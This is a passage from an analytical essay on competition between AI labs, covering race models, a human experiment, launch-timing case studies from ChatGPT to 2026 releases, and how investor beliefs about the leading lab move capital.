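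Armstrong's other extreme assumption is that only the winner's precautions matter, but a lab that comes second may also have a powerful and badly tested system. When Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, the risk rose, partly because losing labs tend to take the fewest precautions and partly because each lab was tempted to rely on the other's. The number of labs also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same industry-wide resources among more firms pushes them towards speed and makes disaster more likely once someone succeeds.

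### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In all the models so far, a lab chooses once and can't react. Real labs watch each other for years, and this changes the effect of information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

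At some point, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past that point. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own.) A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will prefer to stop too, because the rival is now the only one creating the risk. Both firms therefore stop without any treaty or enforcement.

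It can fail if the news arrives late. A firm that stops first stays exposed in the meantime, because its rival is still gaining on it and still adding to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh work out how fast the news has to travel for a simple case:

slowest workable news rate = r × a / (h − a + b)

Here r is how heavily firms discount the future, a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b is the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and h is the rate at which disaster arrives. If news arrives at a rate below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With the paper's example values (r = 0.1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1), the threshold is 1/15, so this equilibrium exists only if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If the units are years, keeping the average delay below 15 is a very easy requirement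 to meet.

The requirement is so loose partly because each firm is sure that the other is rational and would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds that a rival is rational divided by the actual odds. If the actual odds are twice the threshold, that chance is at most one in four.

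Better monitoring doesn't always help suspicious firms, and a half-built verification system could be worse than none. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation, so it would rather wait than stop at an agreed moment. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. In the paper's example, two firms each put the chance that the other is rational at about 8%. They can coordinate on stopping together if news that one has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time, on average, to reach the other. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the news travels even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will follow almost at once.

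The minimum chance of a rational rival is only 8% because the example assumes a technology so dangerous that disaster would be 63% likely within the first unit of time. If the disaster rate falls from 1 to 0.55 and news takes about 2.3 units, the same formulas give a minimum of about 48%. Firms that think the danger is smaller need to trust each other more before they will stop. Two labs can therefore agree on who is ahead and still keep racing, because they disagree about the danger or about whether the other would stop too.

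Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that even an enormous disaster doesn't deter anyone. In Tan's model, whoever comes second gets almost nothing, and a lab that waits suffers its rival's disaster just as it would suffer its own, so the harm from a disaster cancels out of the decision. This result depends on whether a lab's restraint changes what its rival does. Waiting protects nobody if the rival will deploy anyway, but if the rival would see the restraint and copy it, waiting can end the danger, and a larger disaster is a stronger reason to wait. Tan comes close to assuming the conclusion by starting with a race already under way and an opponent that will keep accelerating.

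### Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

Labs are more likely to slow down for a while than to stop forever. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can change speed at any time. The model includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and rises at its own steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is above the threshold, so two firms can avoid all risk by moving at the pace of safety research.

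What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and what a firm does depends on what it expects from the other. In one of the paper's examples, the leader considers waiting for its rival to catch up. Waiting is worthwhile if the rival will then join it in going slowly. If the rival will keep racing regardless, the leader races too, because racing immediately gives it a payoff of 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by waiting. Both firms know exactly who is ahead in either case, and only their beliefs about each other's response change.

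The model applies more directly to the gap between internal and public models when firms see each other's progress only at deployment, after a delay. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race unnoticed during that delay and keep the extra lead. If safety research advances at half of a firm's top speed and models stay hidden for three months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of six weeks of top-speed work before its rival can respond. In the intermediate range of danger, firms keep to the agreement only if the delay is below some maximum.

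Fudenberg and Koh give the equation for that maximum, and solving it for a simple case shows that it depends heavily on the danger. The case uses the values from their other example (own progress raises profits at rate 2, a rival's lowers them at rate 1, firms discount at rate 3, and safety research moves at half of top speed) and assumes a constant rate of disaster once AI passes the threshold. At a disaster rate of 0.55, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 0.04 units of time, rising to 0.27 at a rate of 0.75 and 0.87 at a rate of 0.95. These units don't translate into months, but a modest rise in how dangerous the firms think racing is can help an agreement as much as a large cut in secrecy.

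Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay. But METR has tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and the agreement works only if rivals find out when a lab speeds up. Perhaps an evaluator could keep the labs' scores private and report only whether each lab was keeping to the agreed pace. This would also reduce the danger that Emery and colleagues describe, in which labs learn that they are nearly tied and take less care over safety.

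The models give different results on openness because they concern different decisions. When labs are deciding on a single release and have no time to respond to each other, telling them how close they are can make each one cut safety. Over many months, letting labs see each other's pace helps them restrain each other. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) puts a 2026 model by Biais and colleagues in the same family, in which what competitors can observe affects how much risk they take.

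### When a rival's lead spurs a laggard, and when it discourages one

Learning that a rival is ahead can make a lab work harder or give up. Economists studied this in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms compete to make a discovery that only one of them can own. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, laggards become discouraged in some of these models and overtake the leader in others. A laggard that can't jump ahead may give up even when the gap is small, since the leader can always match its effort and stay in front. If the laggard can skip a step or find a better method, it has a reason to continue.

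The decisiveness formula shows why the size of the gap matters too. Suppose m is 5 and a laggard can improve its score by 0.1 by cutting safety. If it is 0.1 behind, the cut raises its chance of winning from 38% to 50%. If it is 1.0 behind, the same cut raises its chance from 0.7% to 1.1%, which is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster. In a less decisive race, with m at 1, the cut adds 2.5 percentage points to the close laggard's chance and 2 to the distant one's, so the distant laggard has almost as much reason to cut safety. News of a rival's lead should discourage a lab only when the gap is large and the race is decisive.

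A lab that doesn't know it is far behind can't be discouraged by the gap. Emery and colleagues cite work by Bimpikis and others, who found that laggards without information about their rivals work harder than laggards who know their position. Secrecy therefore keeps some labs racing that would otherwise give up. Whether this is good depends on what a lab does once it stops competing for first place. It may put more into safety, or it may sell a cheaper and less tested product.

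Strong hostility between rivals can reverse the effect of a large gap on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may prefer a dangerous gamble to certain defeat. This result contradicts the simple Armstrong rule that a longer lead is never worse for safety. It matters more for hostile governments than for companies that can live with coming second.

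When rivals hear of a breakthrough, they also learn that it is possible, which can encourage them even as the wider gap discourages them. Ding notes that news of progress spurs rivals when they can still catch the leader and discourages them when they can't. Leads among AI labs look catchable, since first place in the public rankings has changed hands within weeks and every lab can hire from the others. The patent-race literature therefore mostly predicts that the few labs at the front will speed up if they believe a rival is ahead.

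### Where the models fit AI labs badly

The least realistic feature of the Armstrong model is its assumption that the race has a finishing line. No single day will settle the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, and both already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. When second place is so valuable, enmity in the model's sense should be low and labs should be fairly careful. But if managers believe that the first lab to automate AI research will pull away permanently, they are in something close to a race with one prize. Their beliefs about whether there is a finishing line may therefore matter as much as their beliefs about who is ahead.

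*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from a different kind of model, in which competitors copy successful strategies. When the final prize is near, unsafe development spreads unless the chance of a setback is high. If going unsafe makes a competitor 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off with safe development once that chance exceeds 33%, but safe development takes over only above 78%. When the prize is far off, the everyday returns from careful work matter more, so a lab that expects transformative AI next year should behave differently from one that expects it in 20 years, even with the same lead.

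Several other assumptions are doubtful:

- A single number can't capture capability, as the conflicting rankings of November 2026 showed.
- Precautions don't always cost speed. A model that does what people intend is also easier to sell, and some safety research improves the product.
- Stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*, whereas a real lab can restart a training run whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh say that their upper limit on how far the race goes no longer holds in that case.
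- Most of the models have two identical players. The real field has at least half a dozen companies in two countries, and some of them give their models away.
- Labs may also hold back for selfish reasons. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to moving first causes premature launches, but that firms may also delay in order to learn from a rival's experience.

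A more basic problem is that these models leave out mistaken beliefs. The players are unsure how capable their rivals are, but they know the true range of possibilities and update their beliefs correctly when news arrives. No player mistakes a flattering leaderboard score for a real advance, or assumes for months that a rival is hiding a capability it doesn't have. The worked example above allows such errors, but its labs still follow strategies designed for players who don't make them.

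The American atomic bomb project also gives some reason to doubt that correcting a belief would end a race. Emery and colleagues attribute some of the risks the project took to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then the project had its own momentum, which a large AI lab could also develop.

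### Experiments with human players

Laboratory experiments on tournaments in general show that people tend to take more risks when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes most of the prize. Very few experiments resemble a technology race. Daniel Zizzo ran one on patent races in 2002. The closest to AI is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played in pairs.

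In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

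The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

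In that analysis, the opponent's last move had the strongest influence. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. This fits the idea of pursuit fairly well, although it could also be imitation or retaliation. The evidence on position is weaker. If both players had just chosen safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

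The risk in this game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas in most of the models a disaster harms everyone, and the players' stakes were tiny compared with a lab's. Most importantly, players could see what their opponents had done, so the experiment measured responses to the actual lead. To measure the effect of belief, a researcher would have to put pairs of players in identical positions and tell some that they were ahead and others that they were behind.

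## When a rival's expected move sets the launch date

### ChatGPT, November 2022

When OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in November 2022, it had only rumours to act on, unlike the players in the race experiment. According to four people cited in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to speed up work on a competing one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30.

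According to the full Reuters story, carried by Inside Retail, OpenAI already had one group working on a "super-assistant" and another, under co-founder John Schulman, working on a chat interface. Managers had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. The rumours reached OpenAI in mid-November, and one person remembered the new instruction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". If March was still the plan by then, a belief about a rival brought the launch forward by more than three months.

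The belief was only half right. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, but had held it back to do safety research. OpenAI seems to have rushed to beat a launch that wasn't imminent. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic was about to release Claude in November, and it didn't do so until March 2023, when ChatGPT already had many millions of users.

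The launch of ChatGPT is the best available example of a belief about a rival having an effect by itself. OpenAI was responding only to what it thought Anthropic would do next. Anthropic had no chatbot on the market, so it wasn't taking OpenAI's customers, and no ranking had changed.

OpenAI also had other motives. A February 2023 New York Times article, republished by Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, includes the same two-week order and reports that some executives worried rivals would upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, though it doesn't name Anthropic. It adds that they expected feedback on an older model to help them improve the new one. Forbes, quoted by Willison (2025), gave a different explanation. It reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November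 after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* describes an executive meeting some weeks before the launch that was spent entirely on whether to release the chatbot.

These accounts are compatible if the rumour explains the launch date and the other reasons explain the choice of product. OpenAI would probably have launched some sort of chatbot in early 2023 anyway. The New York Times and Reuters both relied on anonymous insiders, possibly the same ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Reuters sources also spoke more than three years after the launch, following a long public feud that may have affected their memories. But the New York Times article already mentioned the fear of rivals, and it appeared only about ten weeks after the launch, before the feud was news.

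OpenAI also thought the launch was minor. In an account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. OpenAI saw little risk in rushing because the model was old and it expected few users. A rumour may be enough to bring forward a launch like that, but not the launch of a flagship model.

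### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google hurried next. It declared a "code red" in December 2022, and Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. Google didn't have to rely on rumours, because anyone could use ChatGPT, and about 30 million people had done so within two months.

The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had created a "green lane" to shorten the reviews that check whether new AI products are fair and ethical. On February 6, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100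 billion in market value on February 8, after the press reported the mistake.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, though some of its staff had objected. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee had called Bard a "pathological liar", another had asked the company not to launch it, and the head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team. She replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns on to senior managers, who had approved a limited, experimental release.

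Google was right that it was behind in chatbots on the market, but it wasn't necessarily behind in the technology, since it had been developing its own conversational model, LaMDA, for years. The larger fear, that people would stop using Search, had not come true by late 2025, and Google's search revenue had kept growing. Still, Bard is weak evidence for the effect of belief, because a company whose main business faces a popular new competitor will hurry even if it knows exactly how good everyone's models are. Google may have misjudged how much it would lose by waiting another month or two to check its advertisement, among other things.

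### OpenAI's "code red", December 2025

Three years later, OpenAI in turn came under pressure from Google, which released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman sent staff a memo on December 1 calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to a news report reposted as Aggregoctt's *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*, he postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up daily calls for the people responsible for ChatGPT. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had also paused work on the video app Sora and was worried about paying for $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT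 lost favour.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. It looked like a reply to Google, but OpenAI's executives told reporters it was not, because the company develops several models at once and had been working on this one for many months (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, was more careful, saying that the code red "helps with the release" but was not the reason for launching that particular week (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

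The dates support her view of how the model was developed. Selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", so OpenAI had a working version before the memo. If several means three, they had it by November 20, two days after Gemini 3 came out, and no lab could have built it in two days. It is harder to say whether the launch date moved. A TechCrunch report, reposted as Aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, mentions that some employees had reportedly asked for a later release to improve the model. That suggests pressure to launch, but engineers often want more time, and nobody has published the earlier schedule. The reported requests were about quality in general, so they don't show that OpenAI skipped safety work.

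The code red most clearly affected the products OpenAI didn't launch, because the company moved people and computing power from advertising, agents and video to ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that the code red was a way to improve models faster in areas the company had chosen to focus on.

When Altman wrote the memo, Gemini 3 led most of LMArena's rankings and ChatGPT's traffic had reportedly declined. But OpenAI already had GPT-5.2, or something close to it, which was roughly level with Google's best public model and perhaps better. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* gives a less biased comparison, in which the two models tie at 62 on Artificial Analysis' coding index and GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in competitive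 mathematics, by 99% to 96%. Google may also have had a stronger model that it hadn't released.

A lab can race because other people believe a rival is ahead, even when it doesn't share that belief. Altman presumably knew how good GPT-5.2 was. His memo called it "a critical time for ChatGPT", which is a product, and he was reportedly worried about revenue. The risk that customers might think Google had the better technology and leave was enough reason to race, even if he didn't think so himself.

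### Launches on the same day in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, within minutes of each other according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). Both companies were trying to sell to the same people, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) noted that each was moving beyond programming into a broader range of professional work. Both had also bought advertisements for that week's Super Bowl. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement as "timed" to coincide with Anthropic's, but doesn't explain how OpenAI would have known when that would be.

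Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that this happened again on September 22, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Days earlier, the heads of both companies had called for slower development at the frontier. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI priced its new models at half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6. The article quoted Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who called this a price war.

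That explanation doesn't depend on beliefs about who has the best model. OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, and it released these 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. Nolan therefore says the September models were not frontier releases. That description is a little generous to the companies, since Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 first among all public models a month later.

On October 7 Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, on the same day that OpenAI gave GPT-6 a new interface that can build charts, forms and tools in reply to a request. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, treats the two releases as evidence that the companies are pursuing different strategies, with OpenAI trying to become the place where people start their work and Anthropic trying to make large volumes of work affordable. Haiku 5.5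 cost 90% less than the previous version for short requests. If the report is right, we can infer little about racing from the shared date, because neither product was a response to the other.

### How many coincidences would chance produce?

Two companies that launch something every few weeks will sometimes pick the same day by accident. A simple calculation shows how often. Between January 1 and November 15, 2026, Anthropic released at least 11 models or groups of models to the public and OpenAI at least nine. Fifteen of those launches have exact dates:

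| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Thursday, February 12 | | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark |
| Tuesday, February 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | |
| Thursday, March 5 | | GPT-5.4 |
| Tuesday, March 17 | | GPT-5.4 mini and nano |
| Thursday, April 23 | | GPT-5.5 |
| Thursday, May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| Tuesday, June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | |
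| Friday, July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | |
| Thursday, September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra |
| Tuesday, September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Wednesday, October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | (new interface only) |
| Monday, November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | |

The other five are Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. They belong in the count even without exact dates, because leaving them out would make coincidences look rarer than they are.

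The period had about 220 working days. If each lab chose its days at random, any one Anthropic launch and any one OpenAI launch would have a 1 in 220 chance of sharing a day. There are 11 × 9 = 99 such pairs, so the expected number of coincidences is:

99 / 220 = 0.45

Two actually happened, on February 5 and September 22. With an average of 0.45, the chance of two or more is about 8%.

But the labs don't choose their days at random. Ten of the 13 dates in the table fall on a Tuesday or Thursday. Allowing for each lab's habits raises the expected number of shared dates to about 0.64 and the chance of two or more to about 14%. Any launches missing from the count would raise that chance further. So the two shared dates are mildly surprising, but they don't establish that either lab timed its releases to match the other's.

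October 7 shouldn't count as a third coincidence, because OpenAI's new interface wasn't a model. Including it would appear to reduce the chance to about 3%, but anyone who counts it would also have to count every other product update OpenAI made that year. If there was one notable update a week, chance alone would produce two or three matches with Anthropic's launches.

The same problem affects impressions of the industry as a whole. Five labs make ten pairs, so if each lab launches ten times in 220 working days, two labs will launch on the same day about four or five times by chance. Journalists can report each coincidence as a contest between the two labs. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs LMArena (now called Arena), told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow". That prediction is likely to be right, because OpenAI launched something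 every five weeks on average.

The February 5 launches remain suspicious because they were minutes apart. Two announcements at random times in an eight-hour day would fall within ten minutes of each other about 4% of the time. The chance would be much higher if both companies tend to announce at the same hour of the morning. One lab could also have learned the other's schedule, for instance from a customer testing unreleased models for both. A simple reaction to the rival's announcement is the least likely explanation, since a company can't launch within minutes unless it has already prepared.

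Even a lab that deliberately schedules a launch to clash with a rival's event may not think it is behind. It might only want to deny the rival a day of publicity, which may be why OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. A lab can do this without knowing anything about the rival's model, as long as it knows the date.

Some launch dates have nothing to do with rivals. According to The Information, Altman told staff in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. Such requests can delay models that are ready, and several delayed models may then launch close together once officials are satisfied.

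### When it pays to go first

*AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, gives a reason why expecting a rival to launch can be enough to make a firm launch too. In the model, two firms each have a new AI product, which may be unsafe, and two periods in which to sell it. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe product causes a disaster that costs its maker L. A firm can launch in the first period, find out whether its product is safe and withdraw it if it isn't, or it can wait and spend that period testing in private.

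But if a firm waits and its rival launches a safe product in the first period, the rival keeps more than half of the market after the late firm enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this in AI: early users supply data that improves the product, a better model helps its maker build the next one, and customers who have fitted an AI system into their work find it hard to switch.

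Suppose that private testing always finds the problem. Launching at once then has an expected loss, compared with nothing, whenever the danger is large enough:

expected loss = (chance unsafe × L) − chance safe

The gain from going first, if the two periods matter equally, is:

gain = chance both products are safe × (first firm's market share − ½)

A firm gains from launching first only if both products are safe, because otherwise there is no later competition to win. If the rival is going to wait, launching early is worthwhile when the gain is bigger than the expected loss. If the rival is going to launch early too, it is worthwhile when the gain is bigger than half the expected loss, because two firms that launch together split the market and each bear half the loss.

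Some numbers make the consequence clearer. Let L be 1 and the chance of an unsafe product 55%, which gives an expected loss of 0.10. If the two products are moderately similar, so that their risks are correlated at 0.5, the chance that both are safe is about 33%. There are three possible results:

- If the first firm would keep more than about 81% of the market, both firms launch early whatever they expect of each other.
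- If it would keep less than about 65%, both wait.
- In between, each firm launches if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait.

Choi and colleagues call the early launches in the middle range a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first firm keeps 70%, launching early is worth 0.015 more than waiting when the rival also launches early, and 0.035 less when the rival waits. Launching early is therefore worthwhile only if a firm thinks there is at least a 70% chance that its rival will do the same. Both firms would do better if neither expected the other to launch early, since each expects to earn 0.29 if they both wait and 0.24 if they both launch early.

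A rumour that raises a firm's estimate of the chance of a rival launch from 50% to 80% can change its best decision from waiting to launching, even though no product has improved and no firm has moved ahead. This fairly well describes what OpenAI seems to have done in November 2022. The same reasoning suggests that a rival's public and believable promise to wait could be valuable, because it would lower that estimate.

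The result doesn't depend on the 55% chance of disaster, which sounds absurdly high for a chatbot. An immediate launch has an expected loss whenever the chance of an unsafe product exceeds 1/(1 + L), where L is the loss from a disaster divided by the profit from a safe product. If L is 9, any risk above 10% means an expected loss.

The size of the first-mover advantage matters more, and it has probably changed. Reuters estimated that Anthropic needed about three years to catch up after launching Claude a few months behind ChatGPT, so being first was a big advantage in 2022. By 2026 the leading public model was changing every few weeks and many customers could switch quickly, so launching a routine update a week earlier should now bring little advantage. The advantage could still be large for a lab that expects its next model to speed up its own research, but such a lab gets most of that benefit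 by using the model internally, without launching it.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models how much earlier a lab might launch if it fears a rival will release first. In the model, product quality rises with development time at a slowing rate, and the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market. If quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and the first firm gets 60% of the market, Qi's equations imply that a firm with no competitor releases after 2.4 units of time, at 91% of maximum quality. A firm that fears being beaten releases after 0.72 units, at 51%. The effect is very large for a modest advantage, and it depends on firms being unable to improve a product after release, whereas real labs constantly update theirs.

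Qi also argues that such races make release dates cluster, because both firms launch at the same early moment. This doesn't follow from the paper's equations. Once one firm has launched, its rival can no longer be first and does better by taking the full 2.4 units to finish its product. In this model, fear of a rival should lead to one early launch and one late one, which is closer to the releases of ChatGPT and Claude than to those of February 5.

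### When it pays to wait

Competition can also make firms launch too late. If two firms build their products in much the same way, each can learn whether its own is safe by watching the other launch, so each would like the other to go first.

Choi and colleagues' formulas show how this can leave both firms waiting. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 62% chance of being unsafe. Private tests catch 72% of unsafe products, the first firm to launch would keep 60% of the market, and L is still 1. Each firm would expect to earn 0.07 if both launched immediately and 0.04 if both waited. If only one launched, it would expect to lose 0.01, while its rival would expect to earn 0.15. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither launches, even though both would be better off if both did.

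The problem depends on the level of danger and the quality of private testing. With moderate danger and a large first-mover advantage, firms launch too early. With more danger they wait for each other, and with still more they stay out of the market, as they would if they were cooperating. Good private tests leave a firm with less reason to wait and learn from a rival's launch, so they also give it more reason to match that launch.

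There is some evidence of this kind of learning in 2022. Some OpenAI employees doubted ChatGPT's prospects because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days. They learned the wrong lesson, a risk the model leaves out because its firms always interpret a rival's experience correctly. OpenAI also wanted feedback, and a news report from early 2023, reposted by Kowatek, describes people in the field who shared its view that only a public release can reveal real-world harms. Someone who believes that private testing is poor has a legitimate reason to launch early, even without rivals.

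Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, a decision it made months before ChatGPT came out, and gave safety research as its reason. By the time it launched Claude, ChatGPT had been public for more than three months. Anthropic could have learned a lot from watching OpenAI in that time, including how users get around safety features and how many people would use a chatbot. But the chance to learn from OpenAI's mistakes doesn't explain the earlier decision to wait, and waiting for that purpose would be a strange strategy for a company that then had to spend three years catching up.

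## How investors' beliefs about the leader move capital

Anthropic could spend three years catching up with ChatGPT partly because investors kept funding it. Investors back the labs they expect to win, and their money can help those labs win. If they think a lab leads, they pay more for its shares, so it can raise a given sum by selling a smaller stake. The lab spends the money on chips, data centres and researchers, which may produce the better model investors expected. A lab that seems to be falling behind has to sell a larger stake or raise less.

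The post-money valuation, the value of a company immediately after a funding round with the new money included, determines how much of itself the lab gives up:

share sold = money raised / post-money valuation

If a lab raises $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, it sells 6.7% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to sell 13.5% to raise the same amount. If the owners refused to sell more than 6.7%, the lab could raise at most $32.5 billion.

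Still, the extra money a lab raises because of a belief can't easily justify the rise in its valuation. Say a rumour adds $100 billion to the lab's valuation just before it sells 6.7% of its shares. The lab raises an extra $6.7 billion. To make the lab worth $100 billion more, each extra dollar would have to create about $15 of value, and very few investments do that.

The loop is stronger if both investors and suppliers trust the lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, or about $6 of commitments for every dollar it holds. If extra capital supported commitments in the same ratio, each dollar of computing would need to create only about $2.40 beyond its cost. That is still a lot, but no longer absurd for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

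### Where the loop breaks

Labs can't turn investors' money into computing power straight away. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. If a data centre is late, Anthropic has to limit usage, turn new customers away for a while or buy scarcer computing elsewhere, however highly investors value the company.

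Computing power doesn't guarantee the best model either. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, overstates the effect of money by arguing that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. Meta had plenty of cash when it released Llama 4, which started in 15th place on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic is an even better counterexample. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so investors' money can't have bought most of its lead. Customers' payments covered most of the computing. The unspent money may still have helped by reassuring the suppliers who signed those huge contracts.

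A good model may also fail to bring in revenue. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. Taboga (2026) uses this example in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* to argue that customers buy a service, and that the model is only one part of it.

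### How to measure a market reaction

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first work out how the share would probably have moved without the news, using its past relationship with the market, and then subtract that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual drift and b is how strongly the share follows the market. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market falls 2%, the expected return is −3%. If the share falls 5%, the abnormal return is −2%. The researcher then checks whether 2% is large compared with the share's ordinary daily movements, and usually adds up the abnormal returns over several days in case the news leaked early or investors were slow to understand it.

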